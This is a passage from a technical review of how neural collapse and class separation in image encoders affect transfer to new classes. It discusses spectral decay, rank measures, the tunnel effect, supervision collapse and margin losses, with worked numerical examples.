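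As a check, they fitted a new classifier for the original 1,000 ImageNet classes, using 40,000 images that the encoders had not seen in training. This time the softmax embeddings did worst, and embeddings with greater separation did much better. They interpret this to mean that the encoders with greater separation have overfitted to the training classes, although not to the training images.

However, softmax still transferred best to CIFAR-10, even though nine of its ten classes correspond to ImageNet classes. CIFAR's images have a much lower resolution, so a CIFAR aeroplane may differ substantially from an ImageNet aeroplane despite the shared label.

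Even so, the objectives differed much less in accuracy when the data shifted but the classes stayed the same than when the classes were new. On ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy ranged from 21.8 to 24.8 per cent across the nine objectives. The alternatives beat softmax in almost all tests that kept the same classes.

### The argument that collapse carries over

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that an encoder which collapses enough known classes will also collapse new ones, and that this explains why simple classifiers can learn new classes from a few examples. They measure collapse for a pair of classes A and B as

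V(A, B) = (Var A + Var B) / (2‖μ_A − μ_B‖²)

where μ is a class's mean embedding and Var its variance around that mean. If both variances are 1 and the means are 2 apart, V is 0.25. Neural collapse drives V towards zero.

In their argument, if V is small on the training images, it should also be small on other images of the same classes, with a gap that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of images per class. They then treat whole classes as data points. Just as a classifier that fits many photographs can work on a new photograph from the same source, an encoder that separates many classes can, by the same mathematics, separate a new pair of classes. The gap between training classes and new classes shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training classes. Finally, for a task with k classes and n examples of each, they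 bound the expected error of the nearest-mean rule by 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n).

One of the theorem's two main assumptions is that the known and new classes come from the same distribution over classes. For example, if the known classes are a hundred dog breeds drawn at random, the theorem covers another breed drawn the same way, but not sparrows.

The other assumption is that no two classes have the same mean embedding under any encoder that training might produce. The smallest distance between class means appears in the denominator of the bound, and Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a reasonable value. If an encoder trained on dogs gives wrens and sparrows the same mean, that distance is zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem assumes that the encoder keeps new classes apart, so it can't rule out this failure.

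The bounds are also loose. With five classes and five examples of each, the error bound falls below the 80 per cent error of random guessing only when V is under about 0.01.

In their experiments, Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 randomly chosen classes from standard datasets, froze them, and tested them on tasks with five unseen classes. As the number of training classes grew, V on the new classes fell and accuracy with five examples per class rose. Their main configuration, a wide ResNet with a ridge-regression classifier (a simple linear method), reached 58.1 per cent accuracy with one example per class and 72.0 per cent with five on mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. These results were competitive with those of many methods designed for such tasks.

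In the same runs, however, V on the *known* classes was larger with more training classes, since the training task was harder. So the encoders that served new classes best had collapsed their known classes least. This doesn't isolate the effect of collapse, because the number of classes changed at the same time, and more classes presumably meant more images. But it does mean the experiment can't show that tighter known classes cause tighter new ones.

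Galanti and colleagues also found that stopping training earlier helped. In one variant they lowered the learning rate in steps and averaged accuracy over epochs 90 to 100. In another they chose a network from the first 60 epochs, to avoid overfitting to the training data and classes. The earlier networks did better in all six comparisons (three datasets, with one or five examples), by 0.9 to 2.7 points. Some of these gains are within the margins of error, but their consistency is suggestive and fits the mid-training peak that Cui and colleagues observed.

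### When more separation helped

Goldblum, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Unraveling Meta-Learning*, tested the benefit of separation more directly by training for it. They were comparing ordinary training with meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from few examples. Meta-learners that keep the encoder frozen during each task formed tighter classes than ordinary networks of the same design. To test whether tightness explained the meta-learners' success, Goldblum and colleagues added a penalty to ordinary cross-entropy training, equal to the variance within classes divided by the variance between class means.

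The networks were trained on 64 classes and tested on 20 others, five at a time. The penalty improved accuracy in all eight comparisons, which covered two network designs, two datasets and one or five examples per class. On mini-ImageNet, the larger network's accuracy rose from 56.2 to 59.4 per cent with one example and from 76.7 to 78.2 per cent with five. Across all eight comparisons, the gain was 2.0 to 3.2 percentage points with one example and 0.5 to 1.4 with five.

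This contradicts any general rule that more separation harms new classes. The accompanying theorem is narrower than the experiment. If the variance of two classes is less than a fraction ε of their combined variance, a classifier built from one example of each is right with probability at least 1 − 32ε/(1 − ε). The theorem concerns the separation of the new classes themselves, which is not in dispute, and it guarantees better than even odds only if ε is below about 1/65.

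Separation is also not the only way to get good few-shot accuracy. MAML, a meta-learning method that updates the whole network for each task, produced less separation than ordinary training of the same architecture. But a simplified version of MAML reached 48.1 per cent accuracy with one example per class, against 28.7 per cent for the ordinary network. Kornblith and colleagues also cite work by Liu and colleagues in which a modified cosine softmax lowered separation and raised few-shot accuracy, so few-shot researchers disagree.

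### What separates the two sets of results

Class similarity explains much of the disagreement. Goldblum and colleagues drew training and test classes from the same collection, and the theory of Galanti and colleagues assumes the same. An encoder that learns to ignore lighting, pose and background when separating 64 kinds of object also ignores much of what is irrelevant to separating 20 new kinds. But training an encoder on a thousand ImageNet classes does not similarly encourage it to preserve the details that distinguish one car from another.

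*An empirical study of task and feature correlations* gives controlled evidence that similarity between tasks matters. The researchers used an image dataset that let them set how strongly an old and a new task were related, and reused a network trained on the old task for the new one. Accuracy on the new task rose steadily with the correlation between the tasks and between the features they needed. The experiment did not vary class separation, so it supports only the part of the explanation about similarity.

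The number of training classes can't be the main explanation. Galanti and colleagues saw improvement up to 60 classes, but training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes still led to the sharp losses on Cars. More classes do leave room for more distinctions, because a fully collapsed embedding keeps K − 1 dimensions for K classes. Kornblith and colleagues think that much larger datasets with richer labels might reduce the trade-off. They mention two studies in which extra weight decay on the last layer helped few-shot learning after training on very large datasets, but only for some new tasks. They suspect that those tasks shared classes with the training data, though nobody had confirmed this when they wrote.

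The number of labelled examples matters for a different reason. With one or five images per class, a class average is a noisy estimate, and tight clusters reduce the noise. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* gives a two-part bound on the error of the nearest-mean rule. The first part depends on the variance along the line between two class means, divided by the squared distance between them, and doesn't shrink with more examples. The second depends on the total variance within classes and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of examples per class.

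Extra separation can therefore help at first by shrinking the second part, but still do harm if it brings the means of two new classes closer together. The theorem requires at least ten examples, so it is only a guide for one or five, though the smaller gains that Goldblum and colleagues found with five examples are consistent with it. Kornblith and colleagues trained their probes on about 20 images per class for Flowers, 42 for Cars and 95 for Birdsnap. With that many images, noise in the averages matters less and missing distinctions matter more. A task with five random classes is also likely to need fewer fine distinctions than one with 196 kinds of car.

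Changing only the classifier does not reverse the main result. When Kornblith and colleagues replaced the probes with a nearest-neighbour rule, cosine softmax still did far worse than softmax, with 52.7 per cent on Flowers against 83.6. Label smoothing did slightly better than softmax on Birdsnap, with 39.2 per cent against 38.4, although it had been 1.8 points behind with a probe. A little more separation may help a rule that relies on raw distances.

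There is only weak evidence that separation helps up to a point and harms beyond it. The variance ratios in Goldblum and colleagues' work convert to an R² of about 0.24 for the larger ordinary network on mini-ImageNet and 0.44 for its meta-learned counterpart. These values would fit that explanation because they are at the low end of the range that Kornblith and colleagues studied, but the conversion is rough because the datasets, networks and distance measures differ. The temperature sweep is evidence against the explanation, at least for cars, where accuracy had already fallen by 4.4 points when R² rose from 0.236 to 0.358.

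A decisive test would take encoders that separate the known classes to different degrees and test them all on the same new classes, some similar to the known ones and some distant, with one, five and fifty examples. Kornblith and colleagues varied separation but didn't run few-shot tasks. Goldblum and colleagues did run them, but not on distant classes.

### Transformers and large pretrained encoders

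The original experiments used convolutional networks, but many current image encoders are transformers. Theory gives little reason to expect transformers to avoid the problem, because *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the argument for collapse to both ResNets and transformers.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two layers of a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The more collapsed layer had a slightly lower error on the known classes (32.0 against 33.9 per cent) but a higher error on each of eight other datasets, averaging 63.5 against 52.6 per cent. It was better, however, at detecting unfamiliar images. The two layers are also at different depths, so collapse may not explain the whole difference. The result agrees with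 that of Kornblith and colleagues, though it comes from a different experiment.

*When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that "preventing within-class variability collapse to a certain extent" during pretraining improved transfer. The phrase "to a certain extent" matters because an encoder with no compact classes would be of little use to a nearest-mean rule.

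For large encoders trained without class labels, R² may be the wrong measure. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* tracked four methods of training such encoders over 1,000 epochs on mini-ImageNet. Within-class variance along the line between two class means, divided by the squared distance between those means, fell from roughly 0.5–2 to 0.03–0.12. Total variance within classes fell only modestly, and in some cases rose for a while. All the remaining variation within classes would lower an R² computed from these embeddings, even variation in directions that don't affect the decision between two classes.

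The same paper tested existing frozen encoders trained at scale, including CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. On tasks with two mini-ImageNet classes, the paper's bound closely tracked the actual error when learning from a few examples. This shows that new labels can be easy to learn without tight clusters, as long as the remaining variation is perpendicular to the directions that separate the classes. The experiment didn't test the trade-off in supervised training, and it didn't cover distant classes such as car models.

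## How are lost dimensions measured, and do they predict failure on new classes?

Researchers measure lost dimensions by calculating how much the embeddings vary along each direction. Encoders whose embeddings vary in more directions have usually done better on new classes. But measuring the variation doesn't show whether it separates those classes, and embeddings that vary equally along hundreds of directions can still fail to distinguish a wren from a sparrow.

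### From singular values to a single number

A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the directions from a matrix whose rows are the photographs' embeddings, with the average row subtracted from each. The first direction is the one along which the embeddings vary most, and each later one has the most remaining variation at right angles to all earlier directions. A direction's singular value is the square root of the sum of the photographs' squared coordinates along it.

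If four photographs have the embeddings (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the singular values are √18 and √2, or about 4.2 and 1.4. The embeddings vary three times as much along the first axis as along the second. If the last two embeddings were both (0, 0), the second singular value would be zero and one dimension would be lost, even though each embedding would still have two numbers.

Most real embeddings have many singular values that are small but not exactly zero. In *Spatial Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Classification*, Ouali, Hudelot and Tami (2020) trained a network with cross-entropy on mini-ImageNet and found that 30 directions accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in its embeddings.

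Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, summarise the singular values in one number, the spectral decay. They drop the largest value, because it can obscure the others, and divide the remaining D values by their sum, so that each becomes a share s_i. They then take the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, of the uniform distribution from these shares:

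ρ = Σ_i (1/D) · ln((1/D) / s_i)

If four directions each hold a 0.25 share of the variation, every logarithm is zero, so ρ is zero. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give a ρ of about 0.43, and shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 2.08. A higher spectral decay therefore means fewer directions hold most of the variation.

Spectral decay equals the logarithm of the ratio of the singular values' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. A singular value near zero sharply lowers the geometric mean, and a value of exactly zero makes spectral decay infinite, so the measure depends heavily on the directions with the smallest singular values.

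Two other measures, the effective rank and the numerical rank, behave differently. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares, −Σ s_i ln s_i. It equals D when all shares are equal and approaches 1 as one share approaches 1. The numerical rank counts the directions above a cut-off. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) counts a direction if its variance is more than a thousandth of the largest, which means its standard deviation is more than about 3 per cent of the largest. The table applies all three measures to the same four singular values, without dropping any.

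| Shares of the singular values | Spectral decay | Effective rank | Numerical rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | 2.56 | 4 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 | 0.60 | 3.14 | 3 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 1.18 | 1 |

The two middle rows swap places depending on the measure. The embedding with one nearly dead direction is more concentrated than the other by spectral decay, but more spread out by effective rank. Whether one encoder uses more dimensions than another can therefore depend on the formula.

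### Birds, cars and products

Roth and colleagues used spectral decay to study deep metric learning, which trains an encoder directly on distances so that images of the same class lie close together and images of different classes far apart. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, gave it 128-dimensional embeddings, and trained it further with 14 objectives and several ways of choosing example images.

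Half of the classes in each dataset were used for training and the other half for testing. Each half contained 100 species in the bird dataset, 98 models in the car dataset, and about 11,300 products in the online product dataset. The score was recall at 1, the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the same class. Computing it doesn't involve fitting a classifier, so the score depends entirely on the distances in the embedding.

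Objectives with a lower spectral decay on the training images tended to have higher recall on the new classes. The correlation was below −0.63, so spectral decay accounted for at least 40 per cent of the variation in recall.

There are three reasons to be cautious about this figure. The objectives differed only modestly in recall, which ranged from 58.5 to 63.1 per cent on birds and from 70.6 to 81.7 per cent on cars. One variant, which chose its training examples at random, came last on all three datasets, and a single outlier like this can strongly affect a correlation across fewer than twenty points. The encoder had also seen related images before this training began, because ImageNet contains birds and cars.

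Roth and colleagues illustrate their explanation with toy examples. In one, the training classes are four lines of points in a plane that differ only in their horizontal position, and the test classes differ only in their vertical position. A small network trained on the first set mapped all the test points to a single spot. The input included vertical position, but the network didn't need to preserve it to separate the training classes.

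### Swapping positive and negative examples

Their remedy deliberately corrupts the training signal. A typical objective in metric learning, the triplet loss, compares an anchor image a with a positive p from the same class and a negative n from another class:

max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 0.2)

The loss is zero once the negative is at least 0.2 farther from the anchor than the positive is. Roth and colleagues sometimes replace the negative with an image from the anchor's own class. The loss then pushes two images of the same class apart, so the encoder has to represent some difference between them that the labels don't require. In the toy example, making this swap in 0.1 per cent of cases was enough for the network to separate the test classes.

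The table gives recall at 1 in per cent, without and with the swap.

| Objective | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 61.5 → 63.6 | 75.8 → 81.1 | 73.2 → 74.4 |
| Margin (β = 0.6) | 62.5 → 64.9 | 77.7 → 82.4 | 77.4 → 77.6 |
| Margin (β = 1.2) | 63.1 → 63.3 | 79.9 → 81.1 | 78.4 → 78.5 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 62.9 → 63.0 | 78.7 → 80.4 | 77.6 → 77.7 |
| Triplet | 62.9 → 63.3 | 79.1 → 81.2 | 77.4 → 77.3 |

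The margin loss with β = 0.6 improved from 77.70 to 82.37 per cent on cars, the highest result in the study, and spectral decay fell as well. On birds, three of the five gains were no larger than the variation between training runs. On products, only the contrastive loss gained more than a fraction of a point.

The size of the gains fits the idea that too much compression does harm. Roth and colleagues think the contrastive loss gained so much because it penalises any distance between two images of the same class, however small, whereas the triplet loss stops at its margin. The margin loss also gained more with β = 0.6 than with β = 1.2 on all three datasets. β is the starting value of a learned boundary between "same class" and "different class" distances, so the lower value demands tighter classes.

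The lack of improvement on products may have a related cause. Separating a hundred bird species requires at most 99 dimensions, by the K − 1 limit, but separating 11,318 products could use all 128, so training on them may leave few directions unused.

### Is it the number of directions?

The swap is better evidence than the correlation because it changes the training and observes the result. Roth and colleagues also tried the opposite intervention, on birds. Manifold Mixup trains a network on blends of two images' internal representations, and earlier work had found that it compresses the representations of each class. Applied to three metric-learning objectives, it produced more compressed embeddings and lower recall. (The paper's text associates this with a lower ρ, which contradicts its own definition and is presumably a slip.)

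But both interventions change more than the spectrum. *Simultaneous Similarity-based Self-Distillation for Deep Metric Learning* (Roth, Milbich and colleagues, 2021) lists swap rates for the margin loss of 40 per cent on birds, 35 per cent on cars and 15 per cent on products. At such rates, the swap adds a lot of noise to the training signal, which can reduce overfitting by itself. It also directly loosens the classes by pushing images of the same class apart. The better recall could come from these looser classes, with the flatter spectrum as a side effect.

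In 2020, Roth and colleagues measured distances that are relevant to this alternative. They divided the average distance within classes by the average distance between class means and called the ratio "embedding space density". A higher density means that classes are larger relative to the gaps between them, so the classes are less separated. The 2021 paper likewise describes a high density as the absence of aggressive clustering.

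On birds and cars, denser embeddings tended to have higher recall. Kornblith and colleagues similarly found that ImageNet classifiers with greater class separation tended to transfer worse. On products, the relationship was unclear, perhaps because the training classes have only about five images each, which makes the distances hard to estimate. Spectral decay correlated consistently with recall on all three datasets, but none of the distance measures did. This is some evidence that the spectrum contains information beyond class separation, but it comes from the same small set of objectives.

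Later methods have not separated the two explanations. In *Improving Generalization of Metric Learning via Listwise Self-distillation*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2022) use the similarities the network computed in the previous epoch as softer training targets, so that a Bengal cat, for example, can stay a little farther from other cats and a little closer to leopards. They report that classes became less compact and that recognition of new classes improved, which fits either explanation.

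The 2021 method of Roth and colleagues adds larger embeddings, of up to 2,048 dimensions, that are used only during training. The 128-dimensional embedding learns to reproduce the pattern of similarities in the larger ones. Recall rose by up to about 7 points, spectral decay fell, and density increased. To calculate spectral decay, the researchers dropped the ten largest singular values instead of one, reasoning that the largest values barely differ between networks trained with the same objective. The spectral decays in the two papers are therefore not comparable.

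In the same study, with ordinary training on birds, recall rose from 48.2 per cent with 16 dimensions to 62.7 with 128 and about 66 with 512, then levelled off up to 2,048. The best version of the new method reached 67.7 per cent with only 128 dimensions, so the number of dimensions evidently mattered less than what the extra ones represented.

### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk and colleagues compared layers within the same network, so the training objective was the same for every layer. They trained fully connected networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on small images and fitted a linear probe to each layer. In the VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on the seventh of 19 layers achieved over 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy. They call the later layers, which add little accuracy, the tunnel.

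Within the tunnel, the numerical rank of the embeddings fell to about ten, the number of CIFAR-10 classes. The researchers then fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100, which the network had not learned. Accuracy on these classes fell across the tunnel's layers, along with the rank. In most of the experiments, the best layer for new classes was the last one before the tunnel.

The length of the tunnel depended on the number of known classes. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained on more of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested on CIFAR-10, the tunnel was shorter and accuracy dropped later. More images alone didn't shorten the tunnel in VGG-19, where it began at the same layer for CIFAR-10 and for CINIC-10, which also has ten classes but far more images. Adding layers to the fully connected networks only made the tunnel longer.

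In ResNet-34, the tunnel on CIFAR-10 began around layer 20, but the rank rose sharply at layer 29 before falling again, and it stayed higher than in the other networks. The steady decline in VGG-19 may therefore not be typical of ResNets, which most of the experiments in the earlier sections used.

The timing also counts against rank as the only explanation. In VGG-19, the rank of the deeper layers fell close to the number of classes within the first 75 training steps and stayed there, but Cui and colleagues found that transfer peaked around the middle of training and then declined. They used a different network and dataset, though if rank behaves similarly there, something else must explain the later decline. Class separation is one candidate, because the clusters in VGG-19 also contracted and moved apart from layer to layer.

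### Lost dimensions without labels

Encoders trained without class labels can lose dimensions too. Contrastive learning pushes apart the embeddings of different photographs, which prevents complete collapse. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) shows that the embeddings still end up in a lower-dimensional part of the space, and identifies two causes.

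The first is strong augmentation, meaning large random changes to the training images. Suppose random recolouring changes a photograph's colours more than colour varies between birds. The encoder can then match two altered copies of the same photograph more easily by ignoring colour than by representing it, so the colour direction shrinks. An ornithologist who needs plumage colour would lose it, even though no label marked it as irrelevant.

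The second cause is that gradient descent tends to favour solutions with few directions. A simplified network with two linear layers shows how this can happen. If each layer multiplies a direction by a, the direction's overall strength is s = a². A training signal of size g changes a at the rate a·g, so s grows at the rate 2s·g. Under the same signal, a direction that starts a hundred times weaker grows a hundred times more slowly and may still be negligible when training ends.

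Whether a measurement shows collapse can depend on where in the network it is taken. Many of these methods add a small network, the projector, after the encoder during training and discard it afterwards. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) reports dimensional collapse after the projector but not before it. A low rank at the projector's output therefore does not necessarily mean that the encoder's embeddings, which are the ones used after training, have lost the same dimensions.

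The cookbook also cites two 2022 studies, by Ghosh and colleagues and by Garrido and colleagues, in which measures of dimensional collapse were a good proxy for performance on later tasks. These measures are convenient because they require no labels. But both studies concern encoders trained without labels, so they don't establish that rank predicts how well an encoder trained on dog breeds will work on birds.

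### Why many directions can be useless

A high rank or a low spectral decay doesn't show that an embedding has kept useful information about new classes, because noise can produce both. Suppose one coordinate of an embedding is almost exactly 0 for every wren and 1 for every sparrow, and 499 other coordinates contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two species are equally common, the species coordinate also has a standard deviation of 0.5. With enough photographs, all 500 singular values are nearly equal and the spectral decay is close to its ideal value of zero.

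Yet the distances barely distinguish the two species. The average squared distance is about 249.5 between two wrens and 250.5 between a wren and a sparrow, but noise makes individual squared distances vary with a standard deviation of about 16. Classifying a bird by its nearest neighbour is therefore little better than guessing. Without the 499 noisy coordinates, the embedding would have a rank of one and would separate the two species almost perfectly.

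Whitening can improve the spectrum without adding any information. It multiplies each direction by a constant so that all directions vary equally, which reduces spectral decay to zero if no singular value was zero. Because this multiplication is reversible, a linear classifier with unrestricted weights can make exactly the same decisions before and after. Only results that depend on raw distances, such as recall at 1, change. Spectral decay therefore measures how evenly the variation is distributed, which affects how easily a simple rule can use it, rather than how much information the embedding retains about the photograph.

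The measurement also depends on which images are used. Roth and colleagues calculated spectral decay from embeddings of the training classes. If those classes are dog breeds, a direction along which they hardly differ counts as lost even though birds might vary along it, and a direction along which they vary a lot may be irrelevant to birds. Ouali and colleagues saw this kind of mismatch in mini-ImageNet test images, whose nearest neighbours often showed unrelated things. In one case the embedding responded mainly to beer bottles in the picture, which did not help to recognise the new class.

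A spectrum calculated from all the embeddings also ignores the positions of the class means. It could therefore largely miss an improvement like the one in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, where variance shrank mainly along the lines between class means.

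## Where do examples of a new class land in the embedding?

Examples of a new class often land near known classes, which does no harm as long as different new classes land in different places. If an embedding trained on dog breeds places every wren among the terriers and every sparrow among the spaniels, the two species remain perfectly separable. But both species may land among the terriers and merge. Each species may also scatter over several breeds, which is called prototype fragmentation, and some wrens may then land beside some sparrows. Singular values can't distinguish these cases.

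### Neighbours from the wrong class

In *CrossTransformers* (Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman, 2020), prototypical networks trained on 712 ImageNet classes reached at most about 50 per cent accuracy on other ImageNet classes. A network trained on those other classes reached 84.2 per cent when choosing among the same options. The paper attributes the gap to supervision collapse, in which a network loses any information that its training task doesn't require, even if a later task does. This differs from neural collapse, which describes how the known classes are arranged.

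To see the effect, Doersch and colleagues looked at the nearest neighbours of photographs from new classes, but they first had to change the training. An ordinary prototypical network is trained on small tasks with similar classes, such as several kinds of insect, and is never trained to distinguish an insect from a car. It could therefore give a beetle and a car the same embedding without increasing the training loss. The researchers mixed unrelated classes in each training task and replaced a normalisation step that had let information pass between images.

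They then embedded 130 photographs from each of the 712 training classes and 130 test classes. For each of 1,000 random photographs from the test classes, they found the nine nearest neighbours. Every test class was a kind of device and no training class was, so any neighbour from a training class was wrong.

Only 34.1 per cent of the photographs had any neighbour from the right class, while 55.3 per cent had two or more from the same wrong training class. In one case, all nine neighbours came from a single wrong class. The embedding had still kept some information about the new classes. If the neighbours had been chosen at random, only about 1 per cent of the photographs would have had one from the right class, and fewer than 4 per cent would have had two from the same training class.

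Some of the matches were strange. A knot's neighbours included several gila monsters, and a bassoon's included letter openers. One screw landed near hammers and another near buckeyes, which are large brown nuts. The buckeye pictures didn't resemble one another, since some showed a single nut and others a pile. Doersch and colleagues suggest that the network gives too much weight to one visual pattern it associates with a training class. The two screws show that examples of one new class can land in quite different places.

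The 55.3 per cent figure partly reflects how tightly the training classes cluster. Suppose an image of a screw lies far from every training image, and the closest one happens to be a buckeye. If all the buckeyes sit at nearly one point, they are about equally close to the screw, so its next-nearest neighbours will be buckeyes too. Several neighbours from one class therefore don't prove that the screw lies in that class's cluster. The share of photographs with a neighbour from the right class is closer to what the ornithologist cares about.

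### Does the pattern change with the training?

Doersch and colleagues repeated the test after changing half of the practice tasks to instance discrimination. In these tasks, each photograph is its own class, and the network has to match two randomly altered copies of the same photograph. Two photographs of beagles then need different embeddings, even though they have the same breed label.

In *Supervised Momentum Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Classification*, Majumder, Ravichandran and colleagues (2021) ran the same neighbour test on an encoder trained with one loss that combined class labels and instance discrimination. The table gives the percentage of photographs in each case. The values for random neighbours are calculated from the number of classes.

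| Training | Any neighbour from the right class | Two or more from one wrong training class |
|---|---|---|
| Random neighbours | about 1 | under 4 |
| Prototypical network | 34.1 | 55.3 |
| Half instance discrimination | 48.8 | 43.3 |
| Combined loss | 60 | 39 |

The two middle rows are the better comparison, because Doersch and colleagues changed only the practice tasks. Majumder and colleagues used a smaller network and a different training method, and compared their results with the published figures for the prototypical network. The Majumder result shows that training with labels can produce better neighbours than those in the original test, but it doesn't show why.

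Better neighbours don't always improve accuracy. In separate tests by Doersch and colleagues, instance discrimination raised accuracy on handwritten characters from 49.9 to 68.5 per cent and on new ImageNet classes from 52.5 to 53.7, but lowered it on fungi from 42.2 to 40.7. The result also depended on the normalisation. With averages saved from training, accuracy on birds fell from 71.7 to 60.9 per cent, and the researchers could only guess why. Altering the images without treating each one as its own class reduced accuracy on almost all datasets, so the alterations alone don't explain the gains.

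In *LAVA*, Nassar, Hayat and colleagues (2022) tried a variant with a vision transformer. They used 1,000 clip-art images as queries and measured what share of the ten nearest neighbours came from the ImageNet classes used in training. The share was 25 per cent for an encoder trained on labels, 21.7 per cent for one that started from DINO (a method that trains without labels), and 17 per cent for their own method, which adds information about the meaning of class names.

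These differences are hard to interpret because having fewer neighbours from known classes is not a reliable sign that an encoder recognises new ones better. Clip art may sit near other clip art because the drawing styles are similar, even when the subjects differ. An ImageNet neighbour can also be correct, since 23 per cent of the classes in DomainNet, the wider collection, also occur in ImageNet. In another test, with two labelled clip-art images per class, features trained on ImageNet labels were 22.5 per cent accurate, while DINO features from the same dataset were 15.2 per cent accurate.

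### Crowding close to the known classes

In *Deep Randomized Ensembles for Metric Learning*, Xuan, Souvenir and Pless (2018) measured how close pictures of new classes land to training pictures. They trained a network on 96 car models and embedded pictures of 98 others. For most of the unseen cars, the cosine similarity to the nearest training picture was above 0.9, an angle of less than 26 degrees. By comparison, the means of 96 fully collapsed classes would be slightly more than 90 degrees apart.

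The unseen cars were thus crowded near the known ones, which also makes it hard to recognize them as unfamiliar. But Xuan and colleagues didn't plot the same similarities for new pictures of the known car models, so it is unclear how much closer to the training pictures those would have been.

They reduced the crowding by changing the labels. They randomly combined the 96 car models into 24 groups of four and trained a network to recognise the groups. The unseen cars then landed farther from the training pictures. They also trained more networks with different random groupings and joined their outputs into one vector, which moved the unseen cars even farther away.

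Some of this last effect is arithmetic, because the similarity between two joined vectors is the average of their similarities in the separate networks. A new car may be close to one training picture in the first network and to another in the second, but a high average requires the same picture to be close in both. The car's highest similarity after joining therefore can't exceed the average of its highest similarities in the separate networks, whether or not any individual network has improved.

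However, the joined embedding worked better. With 48 networks, the nearest neighbour of a new car was the same model 86.0 per cent of the time, compared with a published 73.2 per cent for the method Xuan and colleagues used to train each network. Different groupings may help because they merge different classes. If wrens resemble terriers and sparrows resemble spaniels, a network that gives terriers and spaniels the same label may merge the birds, but one that labels the breeds differently can keep the birds apart. If both birds resemble terriers, regrouping the breeds doesn't help in this way, because terriers always share a label.

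Aircraft are an example of this harder case, because all commercial airliners belong to one ImageNet class. Doersch and colleagues trained two networks on the same 712 classes and tested them on aircraft types. Their prototypical network reached 51.6 per cent accuracy. Their CrossTransformer, which matches parts of one image with parts of another before measuring distances, reached 79.7 per cent, or 70.9 with a coarser grid of image parts. Labels that put all airliners in one class therefore don't prevent a network from learning features that distinguish them. Accuracy depends heavily on whether the comparison uses those local details or one vector for the whole image.

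### How a margin can split a new class

The other problem, besides merging, is scattering. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Negative Margin Matters* by changing how far apart the training loss pushes the known classes. Kornblith and colleagues cited the paper's modified cosine softmax as lowering class separation while raising few-shot accuracy.

A margin m is a number subtracted from the correct class's similarity before the network computes its probabilities. With s_y for the similarity to the correct class, s_j for the similarity to another class, and β for a scaling factor, the loss for one photograph is

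−log [ e^(β(s_y − m)) / (e^(β(s_y − m)) + Σ_{j≠y} e^(β s_j)) ]

Suppose there are only two breeds, β is 10, and a beagle has a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the beagle weight vector and 0.5 to the poodle vector. With no margin, the loss is about 0.13. A margin of 0.3 reduces the beagle similarity to 0.4, below the poodle similarity, and the loss rises to 1.31, so training keeps pushing the beagle towards its own class. With a margin of −0.3, the loss is only 0.007, so training does little to move the beagle closer.

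Researchers had used positive margins to make known classes more compact and distinct, especially in face recognition. Liu and colleagues also tried negative margins, and measured the average squared distance between class means and the average variance within classes. On mini-ImageNet, a larger margin moved the means of the known classes apart without changing the variance within them much. For new classes, a larger margin left the means about as far apart as before but greatly increased the variance within each class.

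Liu and colleagues trained a network with two-dimensional embeddings on seven handwritten digits and plotted the directions of the embeddings for the other three. With larger margins, the known digits formed narrower peaks with less occupied space between them, and examples of a single new digit were split among several of these peaks. With a suitable negative margin, more of the new examples could remain between the peaks. The experiment illustrates how a new class can be split, but it is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a network with hundreds of dimensions, because seven classes leave little room in two.

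### Counting how often a class splits

To measure scattering on real photographs, Liu and colleagues applied the original classifier to new classes and recorded which known classes it chose. If p_k is the average probability it gives to known class k for images of one new class, then

P^s = Σ_k p_k²

is the probability that two random images of the new class fall on the same known class. If all robins fall on terriers, P^s is 1. If 60 per cent fall on terriers and 40 per cent on spaniels, it is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. An even spread over 64 known classes gives 1/64, or about 0.016.

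This number affects the variance of the new class. Suppose the robins that land at each breed have the same variance v as the dogs there, and the breed means are all a squared distance D apart. The variance of the robins is then v + (1 − P^s)D/2. If v is 0.2, P^s is 0.5 and D is 1, the variance is 0.45. If training doubles D and leaves everything else unchanged, the variance rises to 0.70, because robins at different breeds are now farther apart.

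Liu and colleagues prove a related proposition, that new classes become less discriminative as the margin grows if the known classes become more discriminative, the distances between new class means shrink relative to those between known class means, and P^s stays below a threshold. Their proof uses a slightly different formula for the variance, P^s·v + (1 − P^s)D, which they state without deriving. The simpler calculation above also gives a threshold on P^s, but a different one.

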